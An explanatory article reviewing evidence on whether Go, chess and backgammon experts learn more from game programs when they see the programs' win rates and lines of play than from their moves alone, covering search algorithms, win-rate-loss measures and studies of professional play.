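# Do human experts learn more from AI when they can see its reasoning, or only its moves?

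## What a game program can show a person, and how learning is measured

When a computer program becomes better at a task than the best people, they can try to learn from it by studying its choices and, sometimes, how it arrived at them. Experiments can test whether experts learn more from seeing both than from seeing the choices alone, and most of the evidence comes from two board games, Go and chess. Programs now play both games far better than any human. Professionals also leave a move-by-move record of their games, so researchers can check whether people played differently once they had a program to learn from.

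In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In the second game, which it won, it played Move 37, a move that Google DeepMind says had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. A professional who wanted to learn from Move 37 could see only the move itself and the moves before and after it. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) report in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* that players discussed among themselves what AlphaGo was doing and how it would have continued, but they could only guess.

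The same professional could run Leela Zero, an open-source Go program released in October 2017, at home. It displays the moves it considered, a chance of winning for each, and the moves it expects both sides to play next. He can enter Move 37 and see its chance of winning, or try a more ordinary move and see how the program would answer. Does any of this help him play better a month later, in a game without the computer?

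Here, a *move* is the program's choice, without any information on how the program made it. *Exposed reasoning* is anything else the person sees, which includes things as different as a single percentage and a page of prose.

### The two games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player who completely surrounds an opponent's stones removes them from the board. At the end, each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and the player who moved second usually gets 7.5 points as compensation. The half point rules out draws. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty.

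In chess, each side starts with sixteen pieces on a board of 64 squares and tries to attack the enemy king so that it cannot escape. Games between strong players often end in a draw.

Chess and Go both have too many possible continuations for any person or computer to examine them all, and Go has far more than chess. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, put the number of possibilities after the first two moves at 400 in chess and 130,000 in Go. A professional game of Go lasts about 216 moves. A good player therefore needs a sense of which moves deserve attention and who is ahead.

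Programs have more of both than people do. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, which many regard as the strongest Go program. He started each game with two extra stones on the board, an advantage of about 18 points, and won two. Before the match, he said, "It is currently impossible to beat artificial intelligence in an even game," according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

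### How a program picks a move

Most modern Go programs follow the design of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The same design plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess), so what follows applies to AlphaZero's chess as well as to Go.

The program has a neural network that takes in a board position *s* and gives out two things:

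(p, v) = f(s)

The *policy network* produces the first output, **p**, a list of probabilities, one for each legal move, which suggests which moves are worth considering. The *value network* produces the second output, *v*, a single number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). In AlphaZero and KataGo the two are branches of one network, but the older names are still used. Since Go has no draws, *v* can be converted to a *win rate* with the formula (1 + v)/2, so a value of 0.16 becomes a win rate of 58%. Chess has draws, so there *v* is better read as an expected result than as a chance of winning.

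A program could simply play the move with the highest probability in **p**. It plays much better if it first looks ahead, and this is the job of the *tree search*. The search consists of many short explorations, or playouts. Each one starts from the current position, follows a path of moves and replies through the positions explored so far, and adds one new position at the end. The network evaluates that new position, and the result goes back up the path and updates the average for every move along it. (The original AlphaGo was slightly different. According to *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017), it gave equal weight to the value network and to a quick simulated game played out to the end.)

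How does the search decide where to look next? In KataGo's case, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule. At each step the playout follows the move *m* with the highest score:

score(m) = V(m) + 1.1 × P(m) × √(total playouts) / (1 + N(m))

Here V(m) is the average value found so far below the move, P(m) is the probability from the policy network, and N(m) is the number of playouts the move has received. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The rest is a bonus for moves that have a high probability from the policy network but few playouts so far.

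In this invented example, V is a win rate between 0 and 1, and the search has made 100 playouts. Move A, the obvious one, gets 60% from the policy network and has an average of 0.52 after 79 playouts. Move B, an odd one, gets only 5% and has an average of 0.56 after 4 playouts. A scores 0.52 + 0.08, or 0.60, and B scores 0.56 + 0.11, or 0.67, so the next playout goes to B. If B keeps turning out well, it keeps getting playouts, and after 1,000 in total B may have 660 and A only 290. This is one way a program can end up with a move that looked very unlikely at first.

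When the time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most playouts. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) mentions a common alternative, playing the move with the best average value. The two rules mostly agree because the search gives good moves more playouts, but an average over four playouts is much less reliable than one over six hundred.

*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) explains that the program keeps the numbers from this process in memory, storing each move's prior probability, visit count, average value and the running sum used to calculate that average. Showing these numbers to human players takes little more than printing them, but there can be a great many. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo can weigh 26,000 variations in 20 seconds.

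The network itself learns from games that the program plays against itself. Leaving out a term that keeps its parameters small, training lowers the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p

where *z* is the final result of the game and π records how the search divided its playouts. The first part shrinks as the value estimate gets closer to what happened. The second shrinks as the policy network gets closer to what the search preferred. Nothing in this formula gives the network any credit for having a reason that a person could state.

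Because the program is trained this way, its win rate is a forecast of games between copies of itself, and it can be a poor guide to how a human would do from the same position. In Shin Jin-seo's handicap games, Black starts with two extra stones and a displayed win rate of 99%. Shin, playing Black, lost the first game, and he told an interviewer in Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026) that in practice he had never won from that starting position, even against a weaker KataGo with less time to think.

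### What a person can see

The table lists what one could show a person who wants to learn from a game program. The program already provides what is in the first four rows. The other three need extra work from researchers, teachers or a second program.

| What the person sees | Where it comes from | Does it take part in choosing the move? |
|---|---|---|
| Move | The end of the search | It is the choice |
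| Win rate | Value-network estimates, averaged over the search | Yes |
| Candidate moves | The moves that received the most playouts | Yes |
| Line of play | The most-explored path through the tree, with both sides' replies | Yes |
| Highlighted features (a *saliency map*) | A separate method that marks the parts of the board which most affected the choice | No |
| Internal concepts (*concept vectors*) | Directions in the network's internal activations that researchers match to a recognisable idea | The activations do; the match comes later |
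| Rules or reasons in words | A person or another program writes them | No |

The professionals in the Go studies had the information in the first four rows of the table. Choi and colleagues describe a screen on which the program marks several good moves, colours them so that the best one stands out, and prints a win rate on each. When the player picks a move, the program shows the best replies to it. In a 2019 interview that Choi and colleagues quote, Shin Jin-seo said that understanding the win rate of each move was "the new way I learn". KataGo can also estimate the final margin in points, which International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* lists among the program's attractions as a training tool.

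A few displays don't fit the table well. For example, the network KataGo uses to choose moves also predicts which player will end up owning each point of the board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that the program does not use these predictions in play. Their purpose is to speed up training. A map of them is therefore not a step in choosing the move, although it looks very much like an insight into the program's thinking.

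The explanations in the bottom rows, such as a highlighted square or a sentence, can misdescribe the program's search. A win rate or a line of play, in the top rows, may be wrong about the game but not about the search, because it is part of the search. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes the process that actually produced the output, and someone has to check this for every explanation produced after the fact. The text that language models write before they answer is harder to classify, since it looks like the process but may misdescribe it. People also don't necessarily learn from a faithful explanation. A printout of 26,000 variations would be faithful but nearly useless, while a coach's rule of thumb may help a student a good deal even though the program didn't use it to choose the move.

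The win rates and lines are real parts of the computation, but they explain less than they seem to. *AlphaGomoku* (2018), a paper on a program of the same type for a simpler board game, rightly distinguishes the tree search, whose logic we know exactly, from the network that guides it, which is a black box. In the invented position, the professional wants to know why B is better than A. The screen shows a win rate of 58% for B and 51% for A, and a line of ten moves after B. That line ends in another position with its own number, which comes from the value network. If the line ends with a large group of stones captured, he can see for himself why it favours one side. If it ends in a quiet position with nothing settled, he learns where the program expects the game to go but very little about why that position is good.

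Chess programs did not always have this gap. The 2016 version of Stockfish, then the leading chess program, evaluated positions with a weighted sum of features that people had written by hand, such as material, pawn structure, mobility and king safety. A person could in principle see how much of a score came from king safety. Stockfish searched some 70 million positions a second using this evaluation. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 a second using an evaluation that people could not read in this way, and Silver and colleagues report that it did not lose a game in a hundred-game match against Stockfish.

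Go programs of professional strength have hardly ever had reasoning that a person could read, and they don't explain their moves in words. As a commenter on the forum post *how go players disempower themselves to ai* puts it, the engines "don't communicate off the board". Choi and colleagues similarly write that AI can tell people whether a choice is good or poor but does not yet explain why. Leela Zero showed players its search and the network's evaluation of any position they entered, which Shin and colleagues (2021) describe as revealing the "reasoning processes" of AI. This is far more than AlphaGo's moves alone, and a patient player can learn a lot by entering one position after another and comparing the evaluations. But the reasons for the evaluations remain hidden, so the player has to supply them.

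### Performing with help and learning from it

A person with the program's analysis on the screen will play superbly just by copying the best move, which Korean players call the blue spot. *Aided performance* is how well someone does while the help is in view. It is worth measuring if the help will always be there, but it does not show whether the person has learned anything.

*Retained learning* is how well someone does later, on new cases, with no help. A display that makes the right answer easy to copy could raise aided performance to the program's level without improving retained learning. Working through a confusing line of play could slow a student down today but improve their play next month. So an experiment that tests people with the explanation still on the screen can't show whether they learned from it.

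Official Go games are a nearly ideal test of retained learning because professional players study with programs at home, but tournament rules forbid them to use a program or any other tool during a match. Choi and colleagues therefore reason that if professionals choose better moves in official games after a program's release, their own ability must have improved.

The inference is good but has limits. It assumes that players obey the ban, and it shows that they improved but not why. The test also requires new positions, which are plentiful later in a Go game but not at the start, because opening moves repeat from game to game and a player can memorize a standard opening.

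### Win-rate loss

To say that professionals chose better moves, researchers need a way to grade a move. The final result will not do, since in every game between two humans one of them wins, however well or badly both have played. The studies of professional Go use a strong program as the judge instead. For each position in an old game, the program finds its own best move, and then compares two win rates:

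win-rate loss = (win rate after the program's best move) − (win rate after the person's move)

The program estimates both win rates from the point of view of the person whose turn it was. A loss of zero means the person played the program's move or one just as good. In the invented position above, the program's best move was B, at 58%. If the professional played A, at 51%, his win-rate loss was 7 percentage points.

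We can't judge a player well from one move, so suppose (again with invented numbers) that we follow this player over his first fifteen moves. He matches the program on nine, loses 1 point on each of five others, and loses 7 points on the move just described. He loses 12 points in total, an average of 0.8 points a move.

Three studies use this quantity under different names. Shin, Kim and Kim use it unchanged and call it the Human-AI Gap. Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), subtract it from 100% and call the result the Decision Quality Index. Choi and colleagues average it over a player's first fifteen moves, reverse its sign, and call the result Move Quality.

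| Measure | Study | Formula | Program that judges | Moves examined | Invented player's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-AI Gap | Shin and colleagues, 2021 | loss | Leela Zero | Whole game; main analysis on each player's first 50 | 0.8 |
| Decision Quality Index | Shin and colleagues, 2023 | 100% − loss | KataGo | First 60 of the game, both players together | 99.2% |
| Move Quality | Choi and colleagues, 2025 | −(average loss) | Leela Zero | Each player's first 15 | −0.8 |

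Better play therefore means a smaller Gap, a higher Index, and a Move Quality closer to zero. Apart from the sign and the constant, the measures differ mainly in which moves they count (second-to-last column), and this has a large effect on the numbers. The average Human-AI Gap is 3.52 points, while the average Move Quality is −2.01. Professionals lose most around their 31st to 60th moves, and Move Quality stops at the fifteenth, so the difference in averages doesn't mean that one study looked at weaker players. Losses are also uneven. Half of all moves in the 2021 data lost 1.68 points or less, but a minority of large errors pulls the mean up to 3.52. The 2023 study limits the effect of such errors by using each player's median.

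The 2023 study also stops at move 60, because the 2021 study had found the learning concentrated early in the game. This is a sensible way to save computing time on 5.8 million moves, but it means the Index measures only opening and early middle-game play. A player could improve their Index without getting better at the rest of the game.

A more basic problem is that the program grading professionals is the same kind of program they have been studying with, and in the case of Leela Zero it may be the same program. If players pick up one of its mistakes, the measure will record an improvement. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* shows that even a very strong program can have weaknesses, since it describes programs that beat KataGo by exploiting them. Shin, Kim and Kim are careful to define an "optimal" decision as the best the program can find, which may not be the best possible.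 Still, the programs are so much stronger than any professional that moving towards their choices will usually mean playing better Go. The problem matters most for small differences between good moves, where the program's error may be as large as the difference it reports.

Since a win by half a point is as good as any other, a player who is far ahead can give away several points of territory to keep the game simple, and strong players do. This barely changes the player's win rate, so win-rate loss rightly doesn't penalize safe play. But it also barely registers blunders in a game that is already decided, so a low loss late in a one-sided game is weak evidence of skill.

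## Learning from moves alone

Chess and backgammon players trained with machines decades before anyone could run Leela Zero at home. Most of these machines gave little more than a move or a verdict on a move. What players learned from them gives a rough idea of how much people can learn without seeing a program's reasoning.

### Endgames that a database has solved

Chess endgame databases play certain endings perfectly without giving reasons for their moves. To build one, a program lists every possible arrangement of a few pieces, say two kings, a queen and a rook, and marks those in which the game is already decided. It then works backwards. If the stronger side can move to a decided position, the program marks the current one as a win in one move. If every move by the weaker side leads to a win for the opponent, the program marks that position as lost. It repeats these steps until it can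 mark no more positions. It can then play perfectly by looking up the move that wins soonest or, if it is losing, delays the loss longest.

Unlike a Go program's network, a chess endgame database has nothing hidden in it. If a player asks why the queen belongs on one square rather than another, the complete and faithful answer might be that the win takes 23 moves from the first square and 25 from the second.

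In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne played queen against rook with Belle, a chess program from Bell Laboratories that used a database by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. Browne had the queen, which normally wins. But a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and this ending has no pawns, so Browne had fifty moves to win the rook or give checkmate. DavidMMIX reports in the blog post *Browne v Belle* that Browne conceded a draw after 45 moves in the first game. He tried again in 1978 and won.

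One draw followed by one win is weak evidence that Browne learned from Belle's moves. A grandmaster who has just failed to win a winning ending has good reason to study it, and he can do that from books as well as from a machine's replies. The last 16 moves of the second game consist of repeated *zugzwang*, where the defender would be safe if he could pass but has to move and so makes his position worse. DavidMMIX recommends remembering this method for the ending. Belle's database contains no such advice. Browne could see from its replies that a plan wasn't working, but he had to find a better one himself, and a human annotator had to describe it.

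The ending of two bishops against a knight shows how little people may learn from a perfect verdict. In 1851 the chess writers Kling and Horwitz judged that the bishops could not win if the defender reached a certain position in a corner, and later authorities agreed. In 1972 John Roycroft, a British expert on endgames, showed that the bishops could drive the defender out of that corner, but he couldn't tell whether the defender could set up the same defence in another. Thompson's database then showed that the bishops win, apart from some exceptional short draws, though it may take them 66 moves.

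So players learned from a table of results that the authorities had been wrong for more than a century. But someone who knows that the bishops win still doesn't know how to win with them. A list of best moves 66 moves long is hard to remember, and it becomes useless as soon as the opponent defends differently. People had to turn such results into advice, as the English grandmaster John Nunn did in three books he wrote between 1992 and 1995 on endings that Thompson's databases had solved. The AI researcher Donald Michie wanted machines to teach people what they had found, and by that standard the databases had left most of the job undone.

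### Chess computers as practice partners

An ordinary opponent may be a better teacher than a perfect endgame player. From 1977, shops in Western Europe sold chess computers for home play. The early models played like amateurs at best, but later ones reached grandmaster strength.

In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) measured the effect of chess computers by comparing Western European and Soviet players, who gained access to them at different times. Neither group had access through 1976. Western Europeans gained it in 1977, but Soviet players could hardly get the computers until 1989, because no one in the Soviet Union produced a competitive model and a Western embargo blocked imports. If the computers helped, Western players should pull ahead in 1977 and Soviet players should start to catch up in 1989.

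The study follows about 20,000 players through more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000. Its main equation is

performance(i, t) = player(i) + β × access(i, t) + age(i, t) + year(t)

where *access* is 1 if chess computers were available in player *i*'s region in year *t* and 0 otherwise. The player term absorbs lasting differences in talent. The age term allows for the usual rise and decline over a career, and the year term for anything that affected everyone at once, such as better chess books. What remains, β, is the average improvement that came with access.

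That improvement was about eleven Elo points. Elo is the standard chess rating, on which a novice has about 800 points and a world champion nearly 2,900. A player who leads by *d* points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a win. An eleven-point gain therefore raises a player's expected score against a former equal from 50% to 51.6%.

This gain is small, but it is an average over everyone in the region, including people who never touched a chess computer, because Gaessler and Piezunka knew where players lived but not whether they owned one. By 1987 more than a million West Germans had access to a chess computer, though many were surely not tournament players. The effect on those who trained seriously must have been larger, though nobody can say by how much.

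Western players also improved on two other measures while only they had access. They became more likely to beat Soviet opponents, and their moves got closer to Stockfish's best moves on a measure much like win-rate loss, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. The timing also fits, since the two groups developed in parallel before 1977, diverged until 1989 and then converged again.

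The fall of the Iron Curtain changed many other things for Soviet players, so a comparison within each region is more convincing. In that comparison, Gaessler and Piezunka found that the benefit went to players who were weaker than the best computer on sale that year. The effect shrank when they reran the analysis as if the computers had been 250 or 500 points stronger, as expected if the true cut-off mattered. Weak players gained first, and the gap between strong and weak players grew more slowly in the West than in the Soviet Union during the 1980s.

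Players apparently learn little from a machine they can already beat. This would fit the lack of measurable improvement among Go professionals after the release of Crazy Stone, a Go program weaker than they were. It also fits Bilalić's finding, in *Computers and chess masters* (2024), that the best chess players improved markedly in the late 1990s, with personal computers and the internet, and again in the late 2010s, with programs based on neural networks. However, these later programs also show evaluations and lines of play, and the internet brought many other changes, so neither improvement shows how much players learn from moves alone.

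### Practice or instruction?

Gaessler and Piezunka argue that chess computers helped players by being available when human opponents were not, rather than by teaching them good moves. In their account, players learn by trying a move and getting an intelligent reply, which normally requires another person of suitable strength, and such people are scarce.

They measured scarcity by the number of chess events per player in each country over the previous five years. The benefit of access was about 25% smaller where events were one standard deviation more common. Players with access also entered fewer tournaments, as expected if some had been going mainly for practice.

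The scarcity result is weaker support than it looks, because a country with few chess events probably has few coaches too. So isolated players would have gained the most even if the computers had worked mainly by showing people better moves.

Early chess computers provide another test because they always opened the same way when they played White. This made them dull to play against as Black, so people who trained with them usually took White. Players with access to these computers improved more in their tournament games as White than as Black, but the difference could be due to chance (its p-value is between 0.1 and 0.2). Even if the difference is real, it shows only that people improved at what they had rehearsed with the computer, which we would expect whether the computer helped them through practice or instruction.

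The best evidence is that players who had chess computers didn't learn to exploit blunders as well. Human opponents lose concentration and blunder, while computers of the period had weaknesses but didn't get tired. Gaessler and Piezunka looked at games between Western and Soviet players, and counted a move as a blunder if it was among the worst tenth by the Stockfish measure. An opponent's blunder raised everyone's chance of winning, but it raised it less for players with access to chess computers.

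Instruction doesn't easily explain this, because a machine that points out mistakes and shows the refutation should make its owner better at punishing them. But an opponent that rarely makes this kind of mistake gives its owner little chance to practise punishing it. Practice therefore probably explains a good part of the effect, and Gaessler and Piezunka even suggest that training programs should blunder now and then.

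The computers sometimes offered more than moves. The article quotes an enthusiastic description of chess software that flags every mistake, rates how serious it is and shows the better move. Some players in the sample must have used such features, particularly in the 1990s, and regional data can't separate them from those who just played.

### Backgammon and the verdict of the dice

Backgammon has a well-documented case of experts changing their moves because of a machine's evaluation. Two players race their checkers around a track of 24 points, moving by the roll of two dice. If a checker is alone on a point and the opponent lands on it, it goes back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point are safe and block the opponent from landing there. Each player numbers the points from 24 down to 1 in their own direction of travel.

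Suppose the opening roll is 4-1. Players usually use the four to move a checker from the 13-point to the 9-point, then choose how to play the one. The bolder choice, *slotting*, moves a checker from the 6-point to the 5-point, where it sits alone. If the opponent doesn't hit it, the player can cover it next turn and hold one of the best points on the board. The alternative, *splitting*, moves one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24-point to the 23-point and risks very little. Players face the same choice with 2-1 and 5-1.

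According to Robertie's *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* (2006), players had split with 2-1 for at least 150 years before the 1970s. Then a new generation, many of them from chess, won tournaments with a more ambitious style, and by the end of that decade one could play a whole tournament without seeing anyone split with these rolls.

Nobody could prove the new fashion right. GammOnLine (2000), an online backgammon magazine, explained that a chess player can test a move by working through the replies, but a backgammon player faces 21 different rolls at every turn. The alternative is a *rollout*, which means playing the position after each candidate move to the end many times with different dice and comparing the average results. Playing a hundred games by hand takes several hours. If the results of single games scatter by about 1.3 points around their average, the likely error of an average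 over *n* games is 1.3/√n, or 0.13 points for a hundred games. Slotting and splitting differ by only a few hundredths of a point, so a hundred games can hardly show which is better.

Computers could play thousands of games. The best program was TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero later would. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) reports that the latest version of TD-Gammon finished a forty-game session one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion. In 1992 Robertie published an article on the program that included a rollout comparing an opening slot with the split, and the split came out ahead. A few top players tried the split and won with it, and others followed. Tesauro writes that by 1995 the slot had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

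These players had seen slightly more than bare moves. *Woolsey-Bagai Match*, a match with comments by both players, gives TD-Gammon's figures for an opening 5-1 as +0.021 points for the split and −0.006 for the slot. Such figures score and rank the candidate moves, as the win rates on a Go player's screen do. They include no line of play, because they come from thousands of games that went differently, and no reason for the ranking. Backgammon therefore tests whether experts will change their habits based on a number alone.

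Many did so at once, assuming, as Robertie recalls, that the computer must be right. Some of the top players held out, arguing that a rollout by an early program would make slotting look worse than it is. When the opponent hits a slot, the result is often a *back game*, a difficult defensive struggle from deep in the opponent's side of the board, and the early programs played back games badly.

Playing more games doesn't answer this objection. *Rollouts of Opening Moves from Expert BG(2.1)* (1994), a newsgroup post about another program, reports that slotting was the worst choice for all three rolls, based on 27,216 games for each move. On the assumption above, that many games brings the statistical error below a hundredth of a point, but it doesn't correct any mistakes the program makes in the back games.

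Tesauro explained how TD-Gammon could choose moves well despite large errors in its estimates. The estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but the positions it compared were so alike that the errors were nearly the same and cancelled out. This explanation fits the choice between slotting and splitting less well. If one of them leads to back games more often, the errors differ, and the program may rank the two moves wrongly.

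Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, was more careful than the early converts. In *Opening Rolls* (Woolsey, 1995), he answered a reader who wondered whether Tesauro's claim was true. He warned that rollouts had several weaknesses, including their handling of back games and their failure to account for the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes during a game. He then went through the opening rolls one at a time. Results from later, stronger programs largely supported his judgments.

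| Opening roll | Experts around 1980 | Tesauro, 1995 | Woolsey, 1995 | Robertie, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Slot | Split | About equal | Slot |
| 4-1 | Slot | Split | Split, clearly | Split, clearly |
| 5-1 | Slot | Split | Split, by a little | Split, by a little |

Players who copied the machine in 1992 thus played 4-1 better, played 5-1 slightly better, and replaced a good 2-1 play with one that later programs rated slightly worse. They improved on balance, but they couldn't tell from the number on the screen which changes helped, or by how much.

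### Who supplied the reasons

People worked out why the two rolls differ. In his 1995 post, Woolsey guessed that splitting was clearly right with 4-1 because the checker on the 9-point already gives the player so many good rolls next turn that he need not take a risk for the 5-point. Robertie later found that 30 of the 36 possible rolls make a good new blocking point after 13 to 9. A checker that stops on the 11-point, as with 2-1, helps much less, so the risk makes sense there. He concluded that a player should take fewer risks the more his position is likely to improve by itself. Players can apply this rule to positions that no one has ever rolled out. The programs' verdicts made it possible to find the rule, and they also refuted the older belief that the 5-point was worth any risk.

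Tesauro describes a similar step from a single position to a general idea. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, made an obvious-looking move with a roll of 4-4, and three expert commentators approved. TD-Gammon's choice put two checkers on the 17-point, which looked wrong because experts thought the 21-point was a better defensive base. In a rollout, the program's move came out nearly a tenth of a point better. Experts concluded from results like this that they had generally undervalued the 17-point.

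People can just as easily find a reason for a verdict that is wrong, so an explanation they invent to fit a program's verdict is no more reliable than the verdict itself. Backgammon Galore's *Snowie 4*, a 2002 review of a new program, describes repeated reversals of earlier programs' results, including the return of the slot with 2-1. The reviewer, who was new to the game, felt sorry for experienced players, who had spent long hours making sense of the old verdicts and would now have to unlearn them.

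Looking for the reasons behind an evaluation can also reveal that it is wrong. In one position from a tournament final, Snowie 4 rated a player's move as a blunder that lost 0.125 points. The reviewer saw no logic in this, because 13 rolls would have let the player bring his rear checkers to a better point after the move he played, compared with only 11 after Snowie's top-ranked move. A rollout then put the player's move within 0.005 points of the best move and Snowie's 0.084 behind, so someone who had learned only to trust the original number would have learned the wrong move.

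Backgammon therefore fits the idea that machines supply moves and people supply principles. The endings fit it too, although Browne's two games could hardly have shown otherwise. The chess computers fit it less well. The gain of eleven points came in tournament games, so players retained what they had learned, but they may not have been able to state any new principle. Practice against a strong opponent can evidently improve people's judgement even if they can't put what they learned into words, so generalising from backgammon would underrate how much people can learn from moves alone.

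None of these cases included a group that trained with the same machine and also saw how it reached its choices. A good explanation might have helped Browne master his ending sooner, or it might have added nothing to another fifty moves of practice.

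## Professional Go before and after players could see the program's analysis

Between 2016 and 2020, Korean Go professionals experienced something close to the missing comparison. For nineteen months they could study the moves of a program much stronger than themselves, but little else about it. Then they could see another program's analysis of any position they chose. Shin and colleagues (2021) used the records of official games to find out when the professionals' own moves improved. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) had already reported the main result, with some estimates that the 2021 paper leaves to an online appendix.

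### From AlphaGo's games to Leela Zero's analysis

The study's first date is 15 March 2016, when AlphaGo completed its victory over Lee Sedol. AlphaGo later won 64 more games against top professionals, most of them online. In May 2017 DeepMind released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and then retired the program. Counting the five games against Lee Sedol, players had about 120 games to study, and the 50 self-play games came out only five months before Leela Zero.

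Shin and colleagues point out that players couldn't tell from these games how AlphaGo would have responded to a different move, or which side it rated as more likely to win.

The second date is 25 October 2017, when Leela Zero came out. Its code was public, so developers could build teaching tools on top of it. One of these, Lizzie, shows Leela Zero's candidate moves, win rates and lines of play, along with a graph of how each side's win rate changed over the game.

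Suppose a professional has lost a game in which he thought he was ahead after 40 moves. The graph may show that he was already behind. He can look for the move that most reduced his chance of winning, see what Leela Zero would have played instead, and follow the game that might have resulted. If he doesn't believe the analysis, he can enter the move he prefers and see how Leela Zero would play against it.

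October 2017 marks the start of a period in which analysis became available, so we should expect any learning to be gradual. The forum thread *Lizzie* (2018) dates version 0.4 to April 2018, and its list of changes includes the win-rate graph and a tree of variations. At least one open program was also available in the first period, since Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) date players' access to Leela, the predecessor of Leela Zero, to February 2017.

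Lizzie also shows players a quantity very close to the one the study measures. According to a reply in the forum thread *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ*, the red "blunder bars" on the graph show how big a mistake each move was compared with Leela Zero's best move. A professional who worked on making those bars shorter was therefore practising to do well on the measure that Shin and colleagues later used.

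### Evaluation and strategy

To say what each program revealed, Shin and colleagues use a simple model of a player. He has a way of evaluating positions, θ, and a way of choosing moves, σ. When he faces a position S, he plays

move = σ(S, V(S; θ))

where V(S; θ) is how good the position looks to someone who evaluates it by θ. The same formula describes a program, with a different θ and a different σ. A person and a program may therefore play different moves because they disagree about who is ahead, or because they agree about that and have different ideas of what to do next.

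The player learns when he reviews the game. He may revise θ, for example if he realises that he overlooked weaknesses in an opponent's group of stones, or σ, if he realises that he attacked from the wrong side. The three periods differ in what he can use for this review.

| Period | Material for review | The program's evaluation (θ) | The program's strategy (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2016 | Human moves | No program to study | No program to study |
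| March 2016 to October 2017 | Human moves and AlphaGo's moves | Hidden | Only the moves it played |
| From October 2017 | Human moves and Leela Zero's analysis | A win rate for any position | Candidate moves and expected lines for any position |

Anyone can also download the network's weights from the *Leela Zero* repository. These weights are literally θ, but they are useless to a human reader, so players still have to work out the general pattern from examples. They had about 120 games to learn from with AlphaGo, whereas Leela Zero let them choose their own examples and see a numerical evaluation of each.

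Among its other simplifications, the model treats the opponent as part of the environment, so a player always looks for the best move in the position rather than the move most likely to trouble a particular opponent. Researchers also cannot observe a professional's θ or σ. They see only the player's moves, and if those improve, they infer that θ or σ has changed.

### The games and the grading

Shin and colleagues collected 30,995 games between 357 Korean professionals from the Korean Go Association and other websites, along with 1,357,523 individual moves from January 2014 to March 2020. Complete move records don't exist for every game. At the average length of 216 moves, these graded moves would fill about 6,300 games, roughly a fifth of the total.

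Leela Zero calculated the win-rate loss of every move. The mean loss was 3.52 points and the median was 1.68. Professionals lost 0.39 points or less on a quarter of their moves.

The 2020 paper includes two checks that a lower loss means better play. The simpler one compares winners with losers. Winners lost an average of 3.43 points per move and losers 3.88, as expected if the measure tracks skill. This check leaves out moves after the 150th because Leela Zero assumed the Chinese compensation for the player who moves second, and the Korean games used a different one. Late in a close game, this difference can turn a win into a loss and make the program's win rates unreliable.

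The other check uses a case of cheating. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional played a 33-year-old top player in the round of 32 of a tournament with $175,000 in prize money. The match was held online because of the pandemic, so nobody could watch her. She played extraordinarily well, and people on Go forums debated whether she had used a program. In November she confessed that she had.

Shin and colleagues graded the first 50 moves she made in each of the 52 games of her professional career. Her average loss per move was 1.02 points in the game in which she cheated and 2.35 points in the other 51. The medians were much closer, at 0.60 and 0.75, so the program hardly improved her typical move. It mostly helped her avoid large mistakes, and her losses varied far less from move to move (a standard deviation of 2.13 against 4.30).

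This game is good evidence that win-rate loss can detect help from AI in as few as 50 moves. But it is only one game, and Shin and colleagues knew the player had used AI before they analyzed it. Because the player had help during the game, the result is not evidence about whether people can learn from a program.

Neither check addresses a problem that Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) raise in the first version of their preprint, *Measuring an adaptive change in human decision-making from AI*. If players improve in a way that the program undervalues, the measure won't detect the improvement. Later versions omit this warning, but it matters when comparing two programs. Suppose a professional learned a sound lesson from AlphaGo's moves alone, but Leela Zero undervalued it. The measure wouldn't count what he learned.

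### When the losses fell

Professionals lose little on their first few moves, more as the game develops, and less again towards the end. Shin and colleagues suggest that early stones lie too far apart to affect one another, so good moves are easy to find. Then the stones come into contact, and a player has to think about capturing and surviving as well as territory. Late in the game, the board is so full that there may be only five moves worth considering instead of thirty.

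They drew this curve separately for the three periods. After AlphaGo's victory, the curve dropped by a barely visible amount. After Leela Zero came out, it dropped markedly, but only over each player's first 50 moves. From the 51st move to the 140th, the curve for the last period overlaps the one from before AlphaGo.

A comparison of curves could mislead if different people were playing in different periods. Shin and colleagues therefore averaged each player's losses over his first 50 moves in all the games he played in a given month, and fitted the equation

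loss(i, t) = player(i) + month(t) + error(i, t)

As in the study of chess computers, the player term accounts for lasting differences in strength, so the month term measures how much better or worse the same people were playing in each month. For players who had access to the programs, most of the month terms before Leela Zero's release are statistically indistinguishable from zero. After the release, most of the terms differ significantly from zero, and they keep falling over the following months.

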